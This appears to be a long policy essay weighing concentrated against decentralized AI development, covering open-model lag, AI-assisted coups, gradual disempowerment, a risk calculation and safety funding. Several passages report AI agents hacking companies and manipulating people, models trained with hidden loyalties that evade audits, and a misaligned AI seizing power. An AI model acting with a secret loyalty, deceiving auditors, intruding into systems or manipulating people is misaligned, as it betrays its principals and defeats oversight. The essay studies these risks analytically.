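Researchers measure how far open models lag by finding how many months earlier a closed model reached the same level. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and gets about 2 to 3.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a longer lag on those whose questions are private.

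| Source | Basis | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's combined index | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own analysis | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Open developers may do better on public tests because they can prepare for them, so the private results could be more accurate. Most of these figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models that closed labs use internally.

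Moonshot rated K3 close to Fable overall, but British and American government testers found it well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, The Decoder reports. The testers assessed K3 before Moonshot published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This resembles the testing Amodei wants, except that the testers had no power to stop the release. Three months later, in October, K3.1 Pro's hacking score was more than twice K3's, so a weakness that reassures a government may disappear within months.

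Safety researchers see the lag as time to prepare. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, its developer can warn people, who can then build defences before an open model catches up. Four to ten months is often enough to repair a known flaw in software, but not to prepare vaccines against many possible viruses. It is also much less than Lifland thinks researchers need to align a superintelligence.

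For people who want independence from the big companies, a lag of a few months is a small drawback. A business can do most of its work with AI as capable as last spring's best models and keep control of its data. But Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag will also mean a bigger gap in ability, and the leading companies could gain a lot of power before anyone else has a comparable model.

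The lag also depends partly on the closed labs. Buterin has defended open-weight developers against the charge of being "distillation attackers", but any who do learn from closed models' answers need someone else to build those models first. If Amodei stopped large-scale distillation and chip smuggling, he would probably lengthen the lag without banning any open models. That would give safety researchers more time to prepare and Anthropic a longer lead.

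## Safety research on concentrated power, and whether one AI developer is safer than many

Critics often say that mainstream safety researchers worry about runaway AI but don't question who owns it, and this was once largely fair. *The New AI Policy Frontier* says the older agenda assumed that a few powerful developers would build advanced AI under some government oversight, and then looked for ways to control and align it. By 2025, others in the safety community were studying what those developers and governments might do with AI that worked as intended. Their proposed remedies have little in common with tokens or open weights.

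### How a few people could seize power

Forethought, a research group, considers what could happen once AI surpasses human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but the plotters needed some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. Mature democracies seldom have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Replacing those soldiers with autonomous robots would remove this protection.

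Someone could take control of such an army in several ways. Its developers might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. A company's chief executive might build in a hidden loyalty. A small group with far better hacking tools than everyone else could break into many robots at once, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software. An executive who owned automated factories could build a private army of drones before anyone noticed. A president could also seize power without robots, by using AI to find legal loopholes, prosecute opponents selectively and win elections by large margins until no other institution could resist.

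Most of these plots are easier for people who have much better AI than everyone else, and Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI. Rising costs will leave fewer companies able to compete, and a company whose AI does its research could pull far ahead of the others. Governments may also merge AI projects for security. Inside the leading company, many employees now need powerful models for their work, but AI could replace those employees, leaving only a handful of executives with access to the best models.

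An AI-assisted coup would remain a danger even if alignment were solved, and misaligned AI could make one more dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, a reader points out that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it to seize power, and can't easily use humans to keep it in check at the same time. A misaligned AI could help the plotter win and then seize power for itself.

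### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution while serving somebody else. Forethought describes how such a loyalty could spread. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI that follows orders, then tells it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model passes the loyalty to its successor, and eventually an army buys a later model. Even careful testing by the army might miss the loyalty, because by then the system could be very good at passing tests.

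Researchers have since tried to detect such models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that researchers trained to have a hidden loyalty. Audits that could only query the models seldom detected it, and auditors who knew whom the model served did only somewhat better. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the examples that had taught the loyalty. The problem now has its own literature, including *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI systems against hidden loyalties and backdoors.

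A lab therefore proves little by letting outsiders question its model. Publishing the weights may help, because people can then examine the model's internals. But the most reliable check in this study required the training data, which many open-weight developers keep private.

### Sharing power with a chosen group

Forethought would start with rules requiring developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or plant a hidden loyalty in an AI. Different teams would control different stages of training, and auditors would see both the training data and the model's internals. Immediately after training, the company would compute a short code from the model's weights and store it in several safe places, so that anyone could detect later tampering. Armies would buy robots from several suppliers that used different developers' AI, and no single person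 would command enough of them to stage a coup. The robots would have a remote off switch that worked without the AI's cooperation.

The group's advice on access bears most directly on decentralization. As far as coups are concerned, the worst arrangement is for one person or organization to have a dangerous ability that nobody else has. Publishing the ability would prevent that but might help terrorists and hostile states. Forethought therefore recommends sharing it with a limited group, which would depend on the ability:

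| Ability | Who should share it |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Very few people, under the oversight of several government bodies |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public, otherwise a wide group including all political parties |

Token networks give influence to whoever buys it, so a rich plotter could buy more. Open weights give everyone a model, but the plotter may have a better, unreleased one. Forethought would give influence to people in positions such as legislator, auditor or company employee. This leaves out most of the people decentralized AI builders want to include, and it relies on the companies and governments that might attempt the coup.

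Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It hopes that contracts would be harder to undo than internal policies, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. It also thinks that many people who would seize an easy opportunity would not work hard to create one. Open weights have an advantage over these safeguards because a president can't recall them.

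### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone plotting to take it and without any AI system disobeying its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "alignment" to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI, meaning how far a system satisfies what people want. It argues that these social systems are fairly well aligned today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because the systems need people in order to function.

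Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so businesses mostly have to sell what ordinary people want. If AI does the work, people will earn and spend less, and businesses will have less reason to serve them. States educate their citizens and listen to them partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines to keep order would need its citizens much less. Even harmful ideologies have had to keep enough followers alive to spread them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not need human followers.

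People might hope that one system, such as the state, would correct another, such as the economy. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Sanders's plan for a public fund could have the same weakness.

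In the milder outcome, people are prosperous but decide very little. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

This is a forecast about whole societies, so nobody can test it in a laboratory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Voters might also protect their position while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because companies and countries that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't.

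Decentralization by itself does little about this pressure. A thousand small firms running their own open models would have the same reason as three large companies to replace their staff. Competition might give the small firms more reason, since a small firm with high costs can't survive for long. Tokens could give people some income from AI, but people with that income could still lose their influence, as in the milder outcome.

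Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy and culture AI accounts for, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They also suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, which could outlaw the self-funding agents that some crypto developers want. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries could profit by evading them, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

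Some policy writers propose AI that runs on people's own machines and assists them instead of replacing them, which is close to what many builders of decentralized AI want. *The New AI Policy Frontier* is sympathetic to this approach but warns that it may not remain competitive. In chess, teams of humans and programs had only a brief advantage over programs playing alone. Governments may also resist the approach because they would find it hard to regain control of AI once so many people had it.

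### What blockchain advocates promised in 2022

Blockchain advocates had already offered a remedy for concentrated power. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) argued that a DAO could make ethical decisions binding. They pointed to the 4,000 Google employees who petitioned against military work in 2018. Google gave up a contract, but management could reverse the decision at any time because employees had no vote. Clifton and colleagues also thought that a wider range of people could give models feedback, and that a ledger could hold a permanent public record of AI accidents. All three worked at Algovera, which used blockchains to fund AI projects and paid for the paper.

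They acknowledged several risks. One person could use many wallets to take over a vote. A DAO that discovered a way to build AGI would have to tell its voters before they could decide what to do, and any of them might leak the method. An "AI DAO" with no human members could earn money and buy computing power, and it could be difficult to shut down. The voters might also not be very diverse. In an informal survey of 422 DAO participants, 79% were men between 20 and 40.

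Four years later, several of these risks are easier to see. Lui and Sun have measured how few wallets could control many of Bittensor's subnets, and developers now run agents inside sealed processors to prevent interference. The benefits have arrived more slowly, and most strong open models still come from companies that no DAO governs. An accident record still looks useful, since OpenAI took months to disclose some of its agents' incidents. A ledger could prevent companies from deleting reports, though they would still have to choose to file them.

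Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Counterweights and Complementarities*. They present blockchain as a counterweight to AI's tendency to centralize, but concede that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralization. They also want governments to fund open models, which would not require a blockchain.

### The case for few developers and the case for many

The case for few developers starts from the idea that if one failed attempt to build AGI could be fatal, it is better for fewer developers to try. Fewer developers might also race less and spend more on safety. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and a large project could afford better protection against theft. Plan C, the fallback that Alexander (2026) defends in *Against SURA*, depends on a related advantage, since a few careful companies can pause only while they stay ahead.

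Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds these benefits less certain than they seem. Merging the American companies would stop them from racing one another, but China might try to slow the merged project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. The project would have fewer systems to protect but might attract more serious attacks. Forethought concludes that the overall effect is very unclear and tentatively opposes merging because it would concentrate power.

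Forethought's later report on coups adds that outsiders would struggle to audit a single project that was far ahead of everyone else. The government and the army would depend on it for all their AI, so one hidden loyalty could affect every system they used. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise suggests that having several projects would reduce much of the concern.

Power may still become concentrated even if several developers are building AGI at the start. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the rest of the world. That project could share its models, but nobody could force it to. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects a handful of superintelligent systems to control armies and information. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he favours international agreements,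 hardware that can verify them and a democratic choice of the systems' values. He gives humanity a 25–30% chance of achieving this.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction writer, wants many developers and wide access to their models, which he calls "plural AI". In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he says that competition among several closed companies is much less risky than a single lab, and that open weights make a monopoly even less likely. He wants defenders to have AI so they can secure their own sites, and AIs from different developers to check one another. He accepts that people will misuse open models, as they have misused every technology, but thinks the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism.

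In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam compares this plural world with one in which a single superintelligence keeps everyone safe. He puts the burden of proof on people who prefer the single AI. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

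The history is a good reason to fear a monopoly, but it is weaker evidence that many powerful AIs would be safe, because no earlier technology could pursue goals of its own. The choice Naam presents also leaves out options that many safety researchers prefer. Forethought prefers several developers under close supervision, and MIRI wants nobody to build a superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe. The outcome depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those in charge accountable.

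### Ten developers or one

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether one failure can be contained. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and their failures are independent. If any one failure is fatal to everyone, the risk is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Now suppose there is only one developer. It also has a 5% chance of failure, but there is a separate 20% chance that someone captures it and uses it to rule everybody else. The chance that at least one of these happens is

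1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

On these assumptions, one developer is safer than ten. The chance of capture would have to reach about 37% before one developer was as dangerous as ten. But five developers would carry a risk of only 23%, provided nobody could capture them all. The calculation treats dictatorship as being as bad as extinction, so a single developer would look better to someone who considers extinction far worse.

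The comparison reverses if the other developers can contain a failure. Suppose everyone is safe unless at least six of the ten fail. The risk is then

sum of C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 10 ≈ 0.0003%

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k developers fail. This is about one chance in 360,000.

Competition might make each developer less careful. If it doubled each one's chance of failure from 5% to 10%, the risk would rise from 40% to 65% when any single failure is fatal. When six developers must fail, it would rise from 0.0003% to about 0.015%, which is still tiny. Competition is therefore a strong argument for having few developers only if other developers can't contain one developer's failure.

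### When developers share the same flaws

AI developers don't fail independently, because they use similar data and methods and may share flaws. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's agents began hacking other companies in July 2026 and that an Anthropic agent manipulated people in a similar incident. Two incidents so close together suggest a common cause, but they are too few to show how closely the developers' risks are linked.

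Suppose there is some chance of a hidden flaw that makes all ten developers fail together, while each developer's total risk stays at 5%. With a 2% chance of such a flaw, for example, each developer has about a 3.1% chance of failing for its own reasons if the flaw is absent. The results are:

| Chance of a flaw in all ten | Risk if any one failure is fatal | Risk if six must fail |
|---|---|---|
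| 0% | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 34% | 1% |
| 2% | 28% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

If an accident requires six of the ten developers to fail, even a 2% chance of a shared flaw makes it about 7,000 times as likely. If one failure is enough to cause an accident, shared flaws lower the risk, because failures tend to happen together instead of creating ten separate chances of an accident. In the last row, the developers always fail together, so ten are as likely to cause an accident as one, although they may still be harder to capture.

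People who expect many AI developers to be safer than one therefore need those developers to differ in more than ownership. Communities that adapt the same few base models may differ only in ownership, and Naam's proposal that AIs check one another works poorly if the models miss the same problems.

Capture can also spread through something the developers share. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering from a failure. Suppose a government could replace a compromised AI system with a rival's, go back to an older model, or return the work to human staff. If all three options depended on one cloud company's computers, whoever controlled that company could block all three, no matter how many developers there were.

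The calculation also treats the developers as equals. If one is far ahead, the other nine may be unable to contain its failure even if all of their own systems work.

### What would change Naam's mind

Naam said that to change his preference for plural AI, he would need to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". If one model could kill everyone, the others could not contain its failure, and each additional developer would increase the danger.

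Many safety researchers already believe this, including those at MIRI. Others give high estimates of the overall danger. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. But his figure could include disasters that many systems cause together, while Naam is asking about one model acting alone.

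Even if Naam came to believe it, he would not have to support a single developer. He could join MIRI in wanting nobody to build such a model for now. In the calculation, a world with no developers has no risk of either kind, but in practice some group of governments would need enough power to enforce a ban.

People can contain a failure more easily if they notice it quickly and if defence is easier than attack, which Buterin hopes to bring about. None of the agent incidents of 2026 became a catastrophe, which is some evidence that people can survive failures by agents as capable as those. But a more capable agent could do much more harm before anyone noticed.

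## What each side funds

At March 2026 prices, Bittensor issues about $440 million of new tokens a year to participants in its network. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $570 million in 2025. Decentralized AI has plenty of money, but its builders spend it mostly on computing power, AI services and new systems. Much less seems to go to finding out whether a model has the goals people intended.

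### Tokens, grants and investments

The Bittensor figure is Maymin's estimate of $1.2 million a day multiplied by 365, so it rises and falls with the token's price. Unlike with a grant, the network creates the tokens it spends, and existing holders pay for them indirectly because their tokens become a smaller share of the total. Under the default split, miners receive about $490,000 a day, validators and their backers receive the same amount, and subnet owners receive about $216,000.

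A subnet that spent this money on finding dangerous behaviour in models would have to compete for investors with subnets that sell computing power or predictions. Most of the people who benefited from safer models would never buy its token, and charities exist partly to fund this kind of work.

SingularityNET gives small grants. In November 2024, its *Democratising AI for Good* (2024) announced more than $1 million for developers who would "push the frontiers of AGI development". The grants site Granted AI quotes an official description of what appears to be the same round, which offered $1.25 million across 14 areas to speed up work on Hyperon and its language, MeTTa. Knowles (2025), in *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants*, reports that the money went to 16 projects, an average of at most about $78,000 each, on topics such as quantum computing and systems that combine neural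 networks with logic.

The fund has since become DEEP Projects. Under its rules, applicants should aim for beneficial outcomes and take measures against harmful ones, so safety is at least a condition of funding, but the first quality listed for the best proposals is "a good value proposition and market fit". Goertzel could argue that Hyperon's design is itself safety research, because he expects an AGI with readable reasoning and built-in compassion to behave better than a language model. If he is right, funding the design helps with safety, but someone still has to test whether the finished system behaves as he expects.

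Venture capital is a larger source of money. The crypto investment firm Paradigm led a $50 million investment in Nous Research in 2025, and Sentient raised $85 million in 2024. Both companies have used some of their money to study how models behave. In 2025, the Ethereum Foundation set up a decentralized AI team, which has worked on a standard for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on the blockchain. The clearest example of funding for defence is Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative, which supports work against airborne disease.

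| Aim | Examples | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, markets and AI services | Bittensor's subnets | About $1.2 million a day |
| New designs for AGI | SingularityNET's grants | Up to $1.25 million in one round |
| Privacy and verification | Ethereum Foundation's standard for agents, Sentient's fingerprints | Part of general budgets |
| Governance | Sentient's work on community ownership | Part of Sentient's investment |
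| Defence | Balvi | Part of Buterin's 2021 donations |
| Research on model behaviour | Nous's RefusalBench, Sentient's Freedom Bench | Part of general budgets |

The examples in the last row measure whether a model obeys its user or keeps the opinions its developer chose. They don't test whether it has a hidden goal or would resist shutdown. Even if SingularityNET had spent its whole $1.25 million on such questions, that would have been about 3% of one grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

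### The alternatives that already work

This pattern may have a good reason. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report for the Decentralization Research Center, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen use 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards to map what people are building outside the big companies. They find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but working alternatives exist everywhere else. These alternatives don't depend on matching frontier systems, and most fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few of those systems.

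A clinic that runs a modest model to sort its own records has little reason to fund research on superintelligence. It needs an accurate model that keeps patients' data private, so funding privacy tools is sensible. Not funding superintelligence research is much harder to justify for Goertzel, who expects human-level AGI in about 2029, or for networks that hope to train models as capable as the big companies'.

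Chips and frontier training are also the two layers that matter most for the dangers both communities fear. A company could leave data storage, small models and payment systems to everyone else and still be the only one with a superintelligence. Based on the map, people who want independence in their daily work have more reason for hope than people who want to prevent a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

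The evidence comes largely from people who favour the alternatives. Three groups, including the Ethereum Foundation, wrote the case studies of their own projects. A count of working systems is also weak evidence of how many people use them. Vance-Law and Bligen plan to publish policy recommendations in 2027.

### Where the safety money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest recent account of philanthropic spending on AI safety. Manifund, which runs a small grants platform, warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that it may count some money twice when one funder gives to another.

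| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
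| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied more than 70% of the 2025 total and should supply more than half in 2026. Its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so the amount for AI may be smaller. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also funding nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is funding the rest. The safety community thus relies on very few donors, even though some of its members study concentrated power.

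Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. That November, it granted Redwood $36.6 million for work on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to be aligned. Some important subjects still get little dedicated money. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI that accepts correction and shutdown, paid out about $207,000 in the first ten months of 2026, although other funders may support the same work.

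The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has broader priorities. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but describes alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". The foundation will fund biological and cyber defence, two of Buterin's four categories, as well as what OpenAI calls AI model safety, which includes independent testing and basic research. If it spends as much as Manifund expects, a non-profit tied to a closed lab could become one of the biggest funders of the kind of defence d/acc recommends. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

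Companies and governments contribute too. Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with backing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropists. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI. These sums don't include what the labs spend on their own safety staff.

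### Grants on concentrated power

Of these funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone furthest in naming concentrated power as a priority. It created two special tracks in its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The Freedom Track was for work against AI that concentrates authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. The Fairness Track included work on resisting monopolies in advanced AI and giving the global majority more say over the technology.

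The fund expected to spend $2–4 million on each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. By Manifund's count, Freedom Track evaluators recommended $31.2 million, the most of any track, and Fairness Track evaluators recommended $8.0 million. Together, the two tracks made up 62% of the $63.1 million round.

The $39 million can't all be counted as spending on concentrated power, because evaluators on every track could consider every application, and someone on the Freedom Track could also recommend ordinary alignment research. Still, the fund gave people chosen for these two tracks far more influence over its money than it had planned. A newer German fund, the GTR AI Safety Fund, lists concentrated power among its subjects and has €50 million to spend over three to seven years.

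Some safety money also supports goals that builders of decentralized AI share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally requires grantees to release their work as open source, with exceptions for work such as tamper-evident hardware that might be less effective if the design were public. It also planned to spend $2–4 million on human self-enhancement, partly to help people keep pace with AI, a goal close to Buterin's proposal that people merge with AI. The Foresight Institute has offered grants of $30,000–100,000 for work that includes local computing, and it requires everything it funds to be open source.

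But Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also include speed limits on AI, certification of data centers and off-switches. The fund is offering a prize of $5–20 million to start inspections between frontier labs. Many builders of decentralized AI would welcome inspections of OpenAI and Anthropic but would fear similar controls on everybody else.

### Buterin's billion-dollar accident

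One of the largest gifts to AI safety came, partly by chance, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In 2020 an anonymous developer called Ryoshi created the Shiba Inu coin, a joke currency named after a dog breed, and sent Buterin half the supply (Fortune, 2021). The creators hoped his name would attract buyers. By the following spring, his coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper.

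In March 2026, Buterin recounted how he had hurried to get rid of his shiba inu tokens before the price collapsed (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*). To reach them, he had his stepmother read him a 78-digit number from a closet in Canada, which he added to another number on a paper in his backpack. He sold some of the tokens and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends effective charities. He split the rest between CryptoRelief, which funded medical infrastructure in India and supported Balvi, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. People in the effective altruism movement had encouraged him to give, according to *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto*.

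Buterin expected FLI to get $10–25 million for its share, since so few people were buying the coin that a large sale would drive down the price. He says FLI raised about $500 million. Its tax filings, in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, roughly support him:

contributions in 2021 − losses on selling assets in 2021 and 2022

= $670.5 million − $123.6 million − $90.0 million ≈ $457 million

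This assumes that nearly all the contributions and losses came from his coins. The billion-dollar figure in Malwa's headline seems to include both halves of the gift, so it is about twice what FLI received.

Buterin says FLI first showed him a plan that covered all the major dangers and included work on peace and on helping people reason better. He complains that FLI later turned to political and cultural campaigning. By his account, FLI explains the change by saying that AGI is coming quickly and somebody must counter the big AI companies' lobbying. He worries that the campaigning could have authoritarian results.

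Buterin's main example is biological safety. FLI wants AI models and machines that make DNA to refuse dangerous requests. He calls this approach "very fragile" because people can get around the safeguards. He thinks its supporters will eventually want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy" company stay ahead of the rest. He made a similar objection to Plan C eight months later. He also repeats his complaint that such rules tend to exempt national security agencies.

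He does praise some of FLI's recent work. He was "heartened" by a declaration on pro-human AI that brought together people from different political camps and countries, and he notes that FLI has studied how to prevent AI from concentrating power.

The accounts only partly support his complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Some of the grants may pay for campaigning too. Manifund found only $7.1 million on FLI's public list of grants for that year, so outsiders can't easily judge how political the spending has become.

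Buterin can't redirect the money he gave FLI. FLI describes him as its largest donor "by far", but calls his gift unconditional and says he has no role in its decisions. Buterin, who invented d/acc, has therefore financed an organization whose strategy he thinks may help to centralize AI.

The crypto exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded safety research and invested in Anthropic until the exchange collapsed in November 2022, which left some researchers without money they had expected. Accepting money from FTX or Buterin did not mean adopting crypto's view of AI, and many recipients still favoured regulation or development by a few careful labs.

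### Who profits from which fear

People who hold AI tokens can profit when others fear centralized AI. If Goertzel's debate with Shapira had persuaded enough investors to raise the $541 million value of SingularityNET's token by 10%, holders would have gained about $54 million on paper, more than forty times the value of the network's grant round. Everstake, a crypto staking company, says decentralized alternatives were built to address the risk of AI being concentrated in a few companies. Everstake has an obvious interest in saying this, but that doesn't change the facts it cites, such as OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026.

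Closed labs have the opposite interest. Rules that kept cheap open-weight models such as Kimi K3 off the market could protect the labs' prices. Fear of misuse could also help them win contracts from governments and businesses that want a supplier they can hold responsible. The investor David Sacks raised the same conflict when he accused Amodei of regulatory capture.

Independent safety researchers have a less direct conflict of interest. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in investigators from Redwood and the evaluation group METR. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood depends on philanthropy, and that the next wave of philanthropic money may come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold assets worth an estimated $370 billion.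 Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion for all causes. If safety researchers relied on this money, a fall in the labs' value would shrink the budget for investigating them, and researchers might hesitate to recommend rules that would reduce their donors' wealth.

Some funders have tried to limit this problem. Coefficient says that when it invests in AI companies, it will normally give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports. FLI and Astralis refuse money from the major AI companies. Nothing comparable prevents a token project's founders from holding the token they promote, and many investors would distrust founders who held none.

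These interests are good reasons to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are true. A token holder may exaggerate the danger of monopoly, or may have bought the token because the danger is real. An Anthropic employee may likewise have joined the company because they sincerely fear misaligned AI. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, both the case against closed labs and the case against open weights would fail, and people would still have to decide how to release the next model.

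Evidence is more useful when outsiders can check it. Lui and Sun both work for another token network, but anyone can repeat their measurements of Bittensor's stake from the public ledger. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on removing a model's safeguards would mean the same whether a closed lab or an open-source group had paid for them. Researchers also deserve some extra credit for publishing results that hurt their own side, as Sentient's did when they broke their company's fingerprints.
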